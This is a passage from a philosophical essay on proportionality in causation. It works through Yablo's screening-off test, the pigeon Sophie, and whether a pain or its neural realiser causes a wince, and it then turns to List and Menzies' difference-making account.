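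The first two conditions may be redundant. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, shows that being required already implies being contingent, given a generous view of what counts as an event. Take the event ⊤ that occurs in every possible world, which one might describe as the world's existing. Whenever C occurs, ⊤ occurs, so ⊤ counts as a more general event than C. If C is required for E, it follows that

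(⊤ & ¬C) □→ ¬E

Since ⊤ occurs whatever happens, this is equivalent to ¬C □→ ¬E, which is contingency. The proof is valid, but one can doubt whether the target's being red is a more specific way for the world to exist. Anyone who understands determination more strictly may want to keep contingency as a separate condition.

Jäger also relies on "enough" to exclude causes with too little detail, so adequacy is hardly needed. That works for the simple deterministic cases Jäger has in mind, but not for the coin. No particular way of tossing it was required for heads, because a slightly different toss might have landed heads too. By the 1992 wording, the toss was therefore enough for heads, and only adequacy excludes it.

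### Screening off

Yablo's later definition is shorter and handles the coin better. It first appeared in "Wide Causation" (1997), and he used it again in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* (2001). It is based on the idea of screening off. One candidate X screens off another candidate Y from E if, had X occurred without Y, E would still have occurred:

(X & ¬Y) □→ E

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* illustrates this with Suzy, who screams as she throws a rock at a window. The window would still have broken if she had thrown the rock silently, so the throw screens off the scream from the breaking. The scream does not screen off the throw, because the window would not have broken if she had only screamed.

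The definitions are then:

- C is required for E if no more general version of C screens it off from E.
- C is enough for E if C screens off every more specific version of itself from E.
- C is proportional to E if it is both required and enough.

The change of wording matters when it is unsettled what would have happened. The toss screens off a particular way of tossing the coin only if the coin would still have landed heads had it been tossed differently. Since it merely might have landed heads, the toss is not enough for heads, and we no longer need adequacy to exclude the toss.

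One may not want to exclude it. If the effect was a matter of chance, it seems reasonable to ask only what affected its chances. Hans Reichenbach's probabilistic notion of screening off, from 1956, allows this. On that version, X screens off Y from E if, given X, adding Y makes no difference to the probability of E:

Pr(E | X & Y) = Pr(E | X)

The toss then does screen off the way she tossed it, because heads had a probability of one half either way.

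In both versions, Yablo compares a candidate cause only with more general and more specific versions of itself. The clapper's swing may screen off the cogwheel's turning from the courthouse clock's boom, but this does not count against the cogwheel, because the swing is a later event in the same process.

### The test applied to Sophie

Suppose that Sophie the pigeon pecks at all red targets and at nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet target, which is also red and coloured, so each of these three properties is a candidate for the cause of her pecking.

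| Candidate | Required? | Enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's being coloured | Yes. She would have ignored a visible but colourless target. | No. She would have ignored a coloured target that was not red. | Too general |
| The target's being red | Yes. She would have ignored a coloured target that was not red. | Yes. She would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. | Proportional |
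| The target's being scarlet | No. She would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet. | Yes. She would have pecked at a slightly different scarlet. | Too specific |

The entries repeat because each counterfactual bears on two candidates. She would have pecked at a red target that was not scarlet, which helps to make red enough and also shows that scarlet was not required. A candidate and a more specific version of it can therefore never both be proportional to the same effect. If the general one is enough, it screens off the specific one, which is then not required. Jäger proves this result for a modified form of Yablo's conditions.

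To be enough for its effect, a cause must screen off every more specific version of itself. Suppose a second pigeon pecks only at reds with some orange in them, such as scarlet and vermilion, and ignores crimson. Her trainers show her the scarlet target. If it had been red but not scarlet, it would most likely have been a neighbouring shade such as vermilion, and she would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet for her too. But red does not screen off orangey red, because a red target that was not orangey would have been something like crimson, which she ignores. For this pigeon, red is therefore not enough, and orangey red is proportional.

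### Why counterfactual dependence cannot do the same work

It may seem simpler to use ordinary dependence and ask whether Sophie would have pecked if the target had not been scarlet. If the trainers would then have shown her a crimson one, she would still have pecked, so her pecking does not depend on the target's being scarlet, which is the right result.

But suppose the trainers own only two targets, one scarlet and one green, and choose between them at random. If the target had not been scarlet, it would have been green, and Sophie would have ignored it. Her pecking now depends on the target's being scarlet just as it depends on its being red. Jäger uses a case like this, with a crimson disk and a blue one, and sets out the reasoning. With scarlet and green, it is:

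1. ¬scarlet □→ ¬red, because the only other target is green.
2. (¬scarlet & ¬red) □→ ¬peck, because she ignores targets that are not red.
3. So ¬scarlet □→ ¬peck.

Sophie is the same bird with the same training in both set-ups. Only the other contents of the trainers' box differ, and these seem to have no bearing on whether the scarlet target was needlessly specific. Yet Dependence rules out the more specific candidate only if the more general one would still have been present without it, and the trainers can change whether this is so by restocking the box.

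Screening off gives the same answer with either box, because it fixes the target's redness and varies only the shade:

(red & ¬scarlet) □→ peck

To evaluate this, we have to pass over the nearest worlds where the target is not scarlet, since it is green there, and consider slightly more distant worlds where the trainers also own a crimson target. Sophie pecks at the crimson target, so red screens off scarlet.

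Dependence also does not exclude candidates that are too general. If the target had had no colour, Sophie would have ignored it, so her pecking depends on its being coloured. So with the scarlet and green targets, her pecking depends on all three candidates in the table. To exclude "coloured", we have to ask what she would have done with a coloured target that was not red.

Yablo makes the same point with Socrates, who dies after guzzling hemlock. If he had drunk it without guzzling, he would still have died, so the drinking screens off the guzzling, which was not required. Drinking hemlock is proportional to his death, whereas drinking something is too general, because it might have been water. Yablo then imagines that Socrates was such a sloppy eater that he could hardly drink without guzzling. If he had not guzzled the hemlock, he would not have drunk it at all and would have lived, so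 his death now depends on the guzzling. Even so, as Yablo puts it in a passage that Jäger quotes, "not all of the guzzling was needed". Socrates' table manners have no effect on what the poison does once he has drunk it.

### How much of the situation belongs in the cause?

Red is listed in the table as enough, but Sophie would not have pecked at a red target if someone had been holding her still. Whether this counts against red depends on what we include among its more specific versions. If we include only shades of red, this does not count against red, and Sophie's freedom to move is part of the circumstances. If we include any event that guarantees that the target is red, then one such event is the target's being red while Sophie is free to move. Red does not screen off that event, so red is not enough.

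Jäger uses the broader notion and accepts that a proportional cause is then a long conjunction: the target was red, Sophie could move, the target was within reach, there was enough light to see it, and so on. This is close to Mill's whole cause, and the target's being red is one of its conjuncts, or contributing causes. Jäger separates two kinds of selection. Vertical selection finds the right level of detail, and proportionality is a theory of that. Horizontal selection distinguishes the salient cause from background conditions at the same level, and we can deal with it separately.

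Yablo's 2001 formula is stated in terms of parts, and it falls on the broader side because a conjunct is an intensive part of a conjunction. This seems to be an advantage in the case of the bird trained to peck at patches that are red and round. She would ignore a red square, so redness alone is not enough, and the proportional cause is the patch's being both red and round. Under a definition limited to shades of red, the shape would be a mere circumstance, though she was trained to respond to it as much as to the colour.

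But a notion that is too broad has absurd results. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* considers a longer event, a rock's being thrown and hitting a window, which guarantees that someone threw the rock. If the throw had occurred without this longer event, the rock would have missed and the window would not have broken. The throw would then not be enough for the breaking, and the same reasoning would rule out almost any cause that works through intermediate steps. The survey suggests comparing only events that occupy the same time or region, which excludes the longer event. Jäger also needs to restrict which more general alternatives count, because otherwise the target's being red or having a worm on it would screen off its being red.

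The survey remarks that philosophers have written surprisingly little about which versions to compare, given how much depends on the choice. The verdicts on red, scarlet and coloured are the same on all of these views, as long as we count Sophie's surroundings as part of the circumstances.

### Relevance, sufficiency and causation

Yablo distinguishes causation from causal sufficiency and causal relevance. A candidate that is too specific can still be causally sufficient for the effect, and one that is too general can still be causally relevant to it. The cause, in the sense he is interested in, has roughly the right degree of specificity. So the target's being red caused Sophie to peck, but its being scarlet was still sufficient for the peck, and its being coloured was still relevant to it.

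This makes the principle easier to accept, because someone who insists that scarlet did something is not contradicting Yablo. It also raises the question of what difference it makes to reserve the word "cause" for red. If "cause" just means a candidate that passes the test, it is trivial that causes are proportional. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* points out that the claim has substance only if we have some independent understanding of causation, and suggests that proportional causes may have a special connection to explanation or moral responsibility. Yablo's examples also offer some independent support, since people who have never heard of the test tend to think that Socrates died because he drank the hemlock, and that how he drank it is irrelevant.

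### A requirement or a preference?

Yablo's texts differ on how strict the principle is. In 1992 he denied that proportionality is necessary for causation, writing that between two candidates, "normally the more proportional candidate is to be preferred". In 2003 he added that we should balance proportionality against naturalness. But in 2001 he wrote that "c causes e only if" no part of c screens c off and c screens off every whole it belongs to. Taken literally, this principle implies that the target's being scarlet did not cause Sophie to peck.

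Readers disagree about whether Yablo holds the strict view. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) takes him to hold that red is at least the preferable answer and, more strongly, that "scarlet caused her to peck" is false. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* calls it an error to attribute the strict view to him. The wording around the 2001 formula favours the survey's reading. Yablo introduces the formula by saying that we want causes to be proportional "as far as possible", and he concludes from it that the more proportional candidate is a "better candidate" for the role of cause. He had already used the same formula and drawn the same comparative conclusion in *Seven Habits*. He probably intended the principle as a preference and used "only if" as shorthand, though the formula itself contains no such qualification.

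A preference requires some way of ranking candidates, but the definition of "proportional" is all or nothing. A natural rule for comparing a candidate with a more specific version of it is to prefer the general one if it screens off the specific one, and the specific one otherwise. By this rule, red ranks first whatever is in the trainers' box, but the order of scarlet and coloured depends on the box. If the alternative to the scarlet target was green, coloured does not screen off scarlet, so scarlet ranks second. If the alternative was crimson, coloured screens off scarlet and ranks second.

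In 2000, Timothy Williamson suggested measuring proportionality by degree. A cause is too specific to the extent that the effect is probable without it, and too general to the extent that the effect is improbable with it. Combining the two gives the correlation between cause and effect. Suppose the trainers pick at random from twelve targets: one scarlet, three other reds, four in other colours and four with no colour.

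| Candidate | Pr(peck, given the candidate) | Pr(peck, without it) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Scarlet | 1 | 3/11 | 0.43 |

This measure ranks all three and puts red first. But if the box holds only a scarlet target and a green one, red and scarlet both have a correlation of 1, so the measure cannot distinguish them. It has the same weakness as ordinary dependence unless we specify which possible targets count, including some the trainers do not own.

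### The most general sufficient cause

Another definition of proportionality uses causal sufficiency instead of screening off. C is proportional to E if C is causally sufficient for E and no more general version of C is. Sufficiency alone does not limit how much detail a cause can include, so the second condition adds that limit. Starting from everything about the scarlet target, one removes detail as long as what remains still guarantees a peck, and stops at red.

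Michael Strevens developed a theory of this kind in 2004 and in his book *Depth* (2008), though he writes about difference-making rather than proportionality. He starts with a causal model, a set of statements about causes and laws that together entail that the effect occurs. He then makes the model as abstract as possible while it still entails the effect. Whatever remains in the model made a difference to the effect. In a model of Putnam's peg, abstraction would remove the positions of the particles but keep the rigidity and the measurements. Laura Franklin-Hall has proposed a variant that weighs how general a cause is against how robust it makes the effect, so a somewhat more specific cause can be better than a very general one if it makes the effect more robust.

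Strevens's definition and Yablo's usually agree. To see why, suppose that some ways for C to occur would produce E and others would not, and let C⁺ be C's occurring in one or another of the ways that would. If C had occurred without C⁺, it would have occurred in a way that does not produce E. So C does not screen off C⁺, and C is not enough. C can therefore be enough only if every way for it to occur would produce E, which makes C sufficient in the circumstances.

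This argument requires C⁺ to be one of the candidates, which it may not be. The pigeon that pecks only at orangey reds illustrates the problem if we recognise no property between red and scarlet. If her target had been red but not scarlet, it would have been vermilion, and she would still have pecked. Red therefore screens off scarlet and is proportional by Yablo's definition, although she ignores crimson. By the other definition, red fails because a red target does not guarantee a peck, and the proportional cause is scarlet, although she would also have pecked at vermilion. Neither red nor scarlet matches what she responds to, which is orangey red. Both definitions select orangey red if we admit it as a candidate.

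## Did the pain or the brain state cause the wince?

In the woman's case, the pain (M) corresponds to red, the brain state (P) to scarlet, and her wince (E) to Sophie's peck.

Yablo applies the test to pain in reply to an opponent who has given up the exclusion principle. The opponent agrees that the brain state does not make the pain irrelevant, but prefers one cause to two and sees no reason to choose the pain. Choosing it means accepting what Yablo calls the "sheer kookiness" of a non-physical event causing a physical one, apparently for no benefit. Yablo answers that the pain is the better candidate for the cause "to the extent that my wincing would still have occurred" if different neural activity had produced the same pain.

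### Is the brain state required?

Suppose the woman stubs her toe and it hurts just as much, but a few hundred of her neurons fire a millisecond later than they actually did. P is an exact firing pattern, so it does not occur in this version of events. But such a small change would hardly stop the signals from reaching her face, so she still winces:

(M & ¬P) □→ E

The exact timing of those neurons made no difference to whether she winced. The pain therefore screens off P from the wince, so P is not required for it.

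The opponent may reply that P screens off the pain too. If supervenience holds, P cannot occur without M, so (P & ¬M) □→ E is vacuously true. But a candidate fails to be required only when a more general version of it screens it off, and P is more specific than the pain.

A dualist who thinks that only laws of nature connect pains to brain states cannot give this answer. On that view, P could occur without any pain, so the pain is not a more general version of P. The two are separate events, like Douglas's shout and the clockwork, so the proportionality principle does not apply to them, because it compares more and less specific versions of one candidate.

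### Is the pain enough?

To be enough, the pain has to screen off every more specific version of itself, including pains of a particular intensity. Suppose her pain was eight out of ten, and she winces at anything from five upwards. The wince did not require a pain of exactly eight, because she would also have winced at seven or nine. But she would not have winced at a pain below five. Pain as such is therefore not enough, and the proportional candidate is a pain of at least five.

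This does little harm to Yablo's case, since a pain of at least five is still a pain. The everyday claim may also still be true. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, points out that people often use an imprecise expression for something specific. "The pain in my foot" can refer to an intense pain in the left foot without specifying the intensity or the side. Likewise, "she winced because it hurt" can refer to a pain strong enough to make her wince. From here on, M is a pain of that strength.

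Neural activity of a more general kind is a more serious rival. Let N be the kind of activity that normally realises such a pain in human beings, for which philosophers traditionally use c-fibre firing as a stand-in. N is less specific than P, because many exact patterns belong to the same kind. It is more specific than the pain if other creatures, such as octopuses, can have the pain without it. A millisecond's delay in a few neurons leaves N in place, so N screens off P just as the pain does. To be enough, the pain has to screen off N as well:

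(M & ¬N) □→ E

If she might not have winced in those circumstances, this conditional is false and the pain was not enough to cause the wince. N would then be the better candidate for the cause, since the pain would not screen it off. The opponent could also give up the claim that the exact firing pattern caused the wince and still hold that a brain state did.

### Could the pain have had another realiser?

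The conditional about N assumes that a different kind of neural activity could have realised this woman's pain in these circumstances and would still have led to a wince.

Comparisons between species do not establish the first assumption, because even if an octopus feels pain through very different activity, it does not follow that she could have. Tiehen, in *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, describes a more helpful case, in which human brains contain two physical types that realise pain, and a pain that occurs through one could have occurred through the other. Whether human brains are like that is a question for neuroscience. If they are, the nearest worlds where she has the pain without N may be quite similar to ours. If each human brain has only one way of producing this pain, her nervous system has a different design in the nearest such worlds, and it is hard to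 say what her face would do there.

If N were the only possible realiser of the pain in any creature, the pain and N would occur in exactly the same worlds, so neither would be more general than the other. The conditional would then be vacuously true, which would be no reason to prefer the pain as the cause.

Kroedel's doubt about x-fibres also applies to whether the woman would still have winced, since new fibres might not have the right connections to her muscles. One reply is to hold fixed the connections between her pain system and her face, so that any replacement has to use them. This seems fair if the question is how much of the neural activity the wince needed, but less convincing if the question is what would really have happened. Changing the fibres while preserving every connection might require extraordinary surgery.

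Functionalists define pain by its typical causes and effects, which gives them another answer. If part of what makes a state pain is that it tends to make people wince, then a state with no connection to her facial muscles is a doubtful case of pain in her. This makes the conditional easier to defend, but it also makes "pain causes winces" partly true by definition, so a critic may doubt that citing the pain explains much.

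The opponent could also propose a still more general neural candidate, the disjunction of all the physical states that would realise the pain in anyone. This disjunction occurs whenever the pain does, so the two are equally proportional to the wince. Tiehen replies to a similar proposal that a disjunction of physical types need not itself be a physical type. For example, being an electron and being a neutrino are both fundamental types, but being an electron or a neutrino is not. If that is right, the disjunction is no more a brain state in the ordinary sense than the pain is.

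The pain is clearly a better candidate for the cause than the exact firing pattern. Whether it is a better candidate than N is much less certain, because that depends on how human brains could have produced the same pain. Yablo's phrase "to the extent that" allows for this uncertainty, but it also means that the argument cannot settle the matter without some neuroscience.

### The wince and the exact movement

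When the woman winces, particular muscle fibres around her eyes contract at particular instants and with a particular force. Let E⁺ be this exact movement. If some of her neurons had fired a millisecond later, she would still have winced, but slightly later or along a slightly different path:

(M & ¬P) □→ ¬E⁺

The pain therefore does not screen off the brain state, P, from the exact movement, E⁺, and the pain is not enough for E⁺. P is a better candidate for the cause of E⁺. P may still contain too much detail, since some of the neurons in the pattern may have no influence on the face. In that case, the proportional cause is the part of the activity that controlled the facial muscles.

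Yablo leaves room for this result in *Seven Habits*, where he says that mental causes are more proportional to "(certain) physical effects". The same pain and the same brain state can each be the better candidate for different effects:

| Effect | If the pain had occurred with a different firing pattern | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| She winces. | She would still have winced. | The pain |
| Her face moves in exactly this way at exactly this time. | The path or the timing would have differed. | The brain state |
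| She resolves to wear shoes indoors. | She would still have made the resolution. | The pain |
| A sensitive scanner records a particular trace. | The trace would have differed. | The brain state |

Vaassen gives an everyday example of the same pattern. Dougie wears a hat every weekday, but he wears boots only on Fridays. One Friday he checks his calendar and puts on both. It seems true that he put on the hat because the calendar showed it was a weekday, but false that he put on the boots for that reason. On any other weekday, he would have worn ordinary shoes.

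Whether the mental state or the brain state is the better candidate for the cause depends on how specific the effect is. Describing the effect in physical terms does not by itself change the answer. *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* gives the example of Marvin, who cries because he is sad that his gecko died, while a complex physical process makes his lacrimal sac secrete tears onto his eye. His sadness is still the better candidate if we call the effect "secreting tears" instead of "crying", because he would presumably have secreted tears even if his sadness had involved slightly different neurons. The exact brain state becomes the better candidate only if we ask why he produced exactly this quantity of tears at exactly this moment.

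Whatever caused the exact movement did not necessarily cause the wince, even if the movement is simply a way of wincing, because a cause of a specific event is not always a cause of the more general one. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses a case of Michael McDermott's in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist pushes a detonator with his left hand instead, and a bomb explodes. The bite caused him to push the detonator with his left hand, which is a way of pushing it. But the bite did not cause him to push it, since he would have done so anyway.

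The case was originally a challenge to the idea that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. If causes must be proportional, there is no chain from the bite to the explosion. The bite caused the left-handed push, but the explosion required only a push, with either hand. Similarly, P can cause the exact movement without being the best candidate for the cause of the wince.

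This answer treats the wince and the exact movement as two events, as Yablo treats the bolt's snapping and its sudden snapping. Someone who thinks there was only one movement can still say that the pain explains why it was a wince and the brain state explains why it took that exact form. But that is a claim about explanation, and it doesn't give the two causes separate effects.

If we count the pain and the brain state as two events, neither is causally idle. The thesis *Causation and non-reductive physicalism* draws on Yablo to defend a similar view, that mental causes fit certain everyday effects better than microphysical ones do. However, *Contrastive mental causation* points out that if we count the mental state as a cause because the effect did not depend on its realiser, we may exclude the realiser as a cause, contrary to closure. Yablo can reply that P was still sufficient for the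 wince, which is all that his premise of physical determinism requires. The paper proposes a contrastive account of causation, on which the mental property and its realiser can both cause the same effect.

### Disproportional mental causation

Tiehen (2011) objects in *Disproportional mental causation* that a mental state can cause an effect to which it is not proportional. We can easily construct a case in which this seems to happen. Suppose the woman unknowingly has a device beside the nerve to her face that would block the signal if her pain occurred through any pattern other than P. This morning the pattern was P, so the device did nothing, the signal passed, and she winced.

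With the device in place, she would not have winced if the pain had occurred without P. The pain is therefore not enough for the wince, and the test favours P. But when her toe hurt, the signal travelled from her brain to her face exactly as it would have without the device. It would be odd to deny that the pain made her wince just because of what an idle device would have done to a different signal.

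Tiehen argues that similar counterexamples arise for every account on which mental states compete with their realisers. This may be because such an account needs a rule for deciding which of the two is the cause. If the rule sometimes picks the realiser, the account implies that the mental state was not the cause in those cases, and in some of them the person may still seem to have acted on the mental state in the usual way. Tiehen concludes that we should stop treating mental states and their realisers as competitors, and considers it a significant advantage of noncompetitive accounts that they can accept disproportional mental causes.

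In *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, Tiehen develops an account of this kind using tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one tomato. On this account, the woman's pain is the same trope as the neural event that realised it, so the two cannot be rival causes of the wince. Pain in general is still not a single neural type, because other pains are tropes of other physical types.

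A familiar argument against this identity is that the pain could have had a realiser of another physical type, whereas its actual realiser could not have belonged to another type, so the two must be different. Tiehen accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. He uses David Lewis's counterpart theory, on which what could have happened to a thing depends on its counterparts, which are sufficiently similar things in other possible worlds. If we think of the trope as a pain, we look for mental similarity, and some of its counterparts differ from it in physical type, but if we think of it as a neural event, we look for physical similarity, and none of its counterparts do.

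On this account, the pain in the device case caused the wince, as expected, because the pain was the neural event that caused the wince. The account also raises the question about Dretske's soprano again, because we can ask whether the event caused the wince by being painful. Tiehen thinks this question is confused because a trope's effects and the types it belongs to both follow from its nature, so no trope causes anything by virtue of belonging to a type. Even if Tiehen is right, we need to explain why, if the firing pattern had been slightly different, the wince would still have occurred but the scanner's trace would not, and Yablo's comparison does explain this.

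Causes and explanations at different levels can also coexist without being identical. Amie Thomasson gives the example of a sock that came out of the wash pink. One explanation is that someone washed it with a new red sweatshirt, and another is that its microstructure reflects light of certain wavelengths. It is easy to accept both because the first is about how the sock became pink and the second is about what its being pink consists in. The pain and the brain state are harder to reconcile because they occur at the same time and are both candidates for causing the same wince.

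### What Yablo can say in reply

Yablo's best reply is to treat proportionality as a preference, as he did in 1992. The case of the device is good evidence against the 2001 formula read literally, which implies that the pain did not cause the wince. If proportionality is a preference, P is still the more proportional candidate in that case, but the pain can be relevant to the wince.

Yablo can also question how much the example proves. The calendar's showing a weekday was not enough to make Dougie wear the boots, and we readily deny that it caused him to wear them. So people do seem to count excessive generality against a candidate cause. They resist doing so in the woman's case probably because the device did nothing.

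Idle devices raise the same problem when the cause is not mental. Suppose a trainer would have covered Sophie's eyes if the target had been any red other than scarlet. The target is scarlet, so the trainer does not move, and Sophie pecks. The target's being red is no longer enough to make her peck, although it still seems natural to say that she pecked because it was red. Adding this trainer can therefore change which property screens off the other, whereas restocking the trainers' box could not.

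One remedy is to hold fixed the fact that the device did not act and ask what would have happened if the firing pattern had been different. The woman would still have winced, so the pain screens off P again. This gives the right answer, but Yablo would need a principled reason for holding that fact fixed. Without one, he could defend almost any candidate cause by choosing which facts to hold fixed.

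The remedy also does not help if the woman's own nerves are selective. Suppose there is no device, but the only connections from her pain system to her face respond just to P. Most of her pains would then never make her wince, and when she did wince, it would be much less obvious that the pain, rather than this particular pattern, caused it. Here it seems reasonable to prefer P as the cause.

If proportionality is only a preference, Yablo is closer to Tiehen than the 2001 formula suggests. Only one of the pain and the brain state can be the best candidate for the cause, but the other can still be relevant to the effect. Tiehen could object that in the case of the device the pain was a cause of the wince in the full sense, not merely relevant to it. But relevance is enough for Yablo's original purpose, because the conclusion of the exclusion argument was that the pain had no causal relevance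 to the wince.

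## When is only the mental state a difference-maker?

Yablo's test compares the pain with the brain state only if the brain state is a more specific version of the pain. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) proposed a test without this requirement. They point out that many physicalists take supervenience to be contingent. On that view, a brain state guarantees pain in worlds physically like ours but not in every possible world, whereas scarlet things are red in all of them.

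List and Menzies start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. A property F makes a difference to a property G if two conditionals are true:

- Presence condition: if F were present, G would be present. In symbols, F □→ G.
- Absence condition: if F were absent, G would be absent. In symbols, ¬F □→ ¬G.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more and does nothing at lower doses. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. Taking more than 50 mg fails the presence condition, since a dose of 100 mg would not have cured him. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the absence condition, since he might have taken 200 mg and recovered anyway. Taking at least 150 mg meets both conditions, so it made the difference. The presence condition excludes causes with too little detail, and the absence condition excludes causes with too much. List and Menzies therefore regard the two together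 as a way of stating Yablo's idea that causes are proportional to their effects.

In *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, Christian List and Daniel Stoljar apply the test to pain and wincing. Both conditionals seem true of the pain. The absence conditional is doubtful for the wincing person's total physical state, because without that exact state they might have been in a slightly different one and still have winced. List and Stoljar add that the physical state could still be a cause in another sense, on which a cause produces or generates its effect.

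### Why the nearest worlds must include more than the actual one

Lewis pictured possible worlds in nested spheres around the actual world, with the more similar worlds in the smaller spheres. He held that the innermost sphere contains only the actual world, an assumption known as strong centring.

Strong centring makes the presence condition trivial because the actual world is the only one to check. The blue wallpaper therefore meets the condition as easily as the pain does.

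A pigeon that pecks only at scarlet sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being red should fail the test, because she ignores other reds. But under strong centring, it meets the presence condition because the target was red and she pecked. It also meets the absence condition, because she would have ignored a target that was not red.

List and Menzies therefore adopt weak centring, which allows the innermost sphere to contain worlds besides the actual one. If it includes a world where the trainers show the pigeon a crimson target, the target is red in that world but she does not peck. Red then fails the presence condition, while scarlet still meets it.

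### When the realiser makes no difference

Suppose that the pain, M, makes a difference to the wince, E, and that P is the pain's actual realiser. The central result of List and Menzies gives the exact condition under which P makes no difference to E. It assumes that P never occurs without M in the relevant worlds, and the proof is short:

1. P meets the presence condition automatically. P and M are both actually present, so the nearest worlds with either of them are in the innermost sphere. The woman winces in all the M-worlds there, and the P-worlds are among them.
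2. Everything therefore depends on the absence condition, which requires that she does not wince in any of the nearest worlds without P. In some of these worlds she may have no pain, and in others she may have the pain through another realiser.
3. In those where she has no pain, she does not wince. Every world without M is also a world without P, so the nearest worlds without M are at least as far away as the nearest worlds without P. If one of the nearest worlds without P also lacks M, it is therefore one of the nearest worlds without M. M meets the absence condition, so E does not occur there.
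4. P therefore fails the absence condition exactly when, in some of the nearest worlds without P, she has the pain and winces.

List and Menzies call the causal relation between M and E realisation-insensitive when this happens, and realisation-sensitive otherwise. One suitable world is enough to make the relation insensitive, so the effect need not occur under every possible change of realiser.

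If P is the exact firing pattern in the woman's brain, the relation is very probably insensitive. In some of the nearest worlds without P, a few neurons fire a millisecond later and she still winces, so P doesn't make a difference to the wince, although the pain does.

List and Menzies take their main example from experiments on monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, which James Woodward had brought into the debate. The researchers recorded individual neurons in the parietal reach region, an area that encodes intentions to reach for particular targets. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate, so many sequences could realise the same intention to reach for a certain piece of fruit. If the actual sequence had not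 occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit.

The experiment supports this only indirectly. It shows that average firing rates carry much of the information about the target, but the researchers did not swap one sequence for another to see whether the monkey still reached. List and Menzies also say that each intention goes with a distinctive pattern of average firing rates. That pattern is a neural property, and it seems to meet both conditions as well as the intention does. This limits the example's support for mental causes, because it rules out the exact sequence as a difference-maker but not every neural candidate.

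### When both make a difference

Now let N be c-fibre firing in general, and suppose that the woman has x-fibres as a back-up. If her c-fibres failed to fire when she stubbed her toe, the x-fibres would produce the same pain. This morning her c-fibres fired normally. Which properties made a difference to the wince depends on how her back-up system is connected and on how easily it might have come into use:

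| Are the x-fibres connected to her face? | Do they take over in any world of the innermost sphere? | Does the pain make a difference? | Does c-fibre firing make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first row, she would still have winced without c-fibre firing, because the x-fibres would have produced both the pain and the wince. In the second row, her c-fibres are so reliable that they produce the pain throughout the innermost sphere, and she winces in all those worlds. If they had failed, she would have felt the pain through her x-fibres without wincing. So the wince depends on both the c-fibre firing and the pain, which makes both of them difference-makers. In the third row, her c-fibres are unreliable, and the innermost sphere includes worlds where the x-fibres produce the pain instead. She is in pain in those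 worlds but does not wince, so the pain fails the presence condition.

### An exclusion principle that runs both ways

Kim's exclusion principle is about sufficient causes. List and Menzies reject it because in cases like Sophie's, a sufficient property makes no difference to the effect, while a more general property does. They then consider a version about difference-makers, on which a property and its realiser never both make a difference to the same effect.

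This revised principle holds in the first and third rows of the table and fails in the second. Kim, as quoted by Jäger, regarded exclusion as "virtually an analytic truth". But if causes are difference-makers, nobody can establish exclusion by analysing the concept of causation. Whether it holds for the woman depends on how her nerves are connected and which situations count as near.

Where the principle holds, it can work in either direction. In the third row, c-fibre firing excludes the pain, as in Kim's argument. List and Menzies call this upwards exclusion. In the first row, the pain excludes c-fibre firing, which they call downwards exclusion. Here the pain cannot inherit the status of difference-maker from its realiser, because the realiser lacks it. This conflicts with a common view that a mental state has an effect only because its realiser has that effect, and with Kim's view that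 a mental state inherits its causal powers from its realiser.

List and Menzies think downwards exclusion is the usual case for mental causes, because people expect a causal claim to remain true under modest changes in the circumstances. They draw on Woodward's discussion of two examples from Lewis. In the first, someone fires a large-calibre bullet at point-blank range, and the victim would have died in almost any similar circumstances. In the second, Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. A rival takes a job in a distant city instead, marries someone she meets there, and has descendants who eventually die. Without the letter these descendants would never have been born, so their deaths depend on it, but people hesitate to say that the letter caused their deaths. Almost any small change, such as the rival's leaving a party earlier, would have broken the connection.

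Fields differ in which changes a causal claim has to hold under. Economists sometimes expect a fundamental causal relation to hold whatever information people have, and geneticists usually expect one to hold even if social conventions change. List and Menzies suggest that claims about higher-level causes typically have to remain true when the physical realiser changes.

If this were a strict requirement, the verdict in the second row of the table would have to change. The pain's relation to the wince is realisation-sensitive there, so the pain would not count as a cause, and the revised exclusion principle would have no counterexample left. List and Menzies can keep both the counterexample and their claim about downwards exclusion only if the requirement is a tendency with exceptions.

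### Butterfield's use of the result

Jeremy Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, uses the result to defend higher-level causes in general. He begins with a case like Sophie's, in which a bull is enraged by a matador's red cape that happens to be crimson. He concludes that adding detail to a description does not always bring us closer to the real cause.

Butterfield argues against what Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober call the master argument for epiphenomenalism, which says that a mental state is causally inert because it has no causal powers beyond those of its physical base. He answers that in many actual cases we have good reason to think the effect could still have occurred if the mental state had had another realiser. By List and Menzies's result, the actual realiser is then not the cause. This answer is convincing for the effects in his examples,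 such as rage or an arm going up. It is less convincing for a later neural state described in as much detail as the realiser, because that state would probably not have occurred with a different realiser.

Butterfield's support is useful because he is sympathetic to reduction. He denies that multiple realisability prevents us from deducing the laws of a higher-level science from physics, even if we have to define its terms by long disjunctions of physical properties. He can still accept the result, because its proof requires only that M can be present without P, not that M is non-physical.

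### Jäger's two objections

Jäger first objects that the absence condition admits overly specific realisers. The condition is ordinary counterfactual dependence, so when the trainers' box holds only a scarlet target and a green one, both red and scarlet count as difference-makers.

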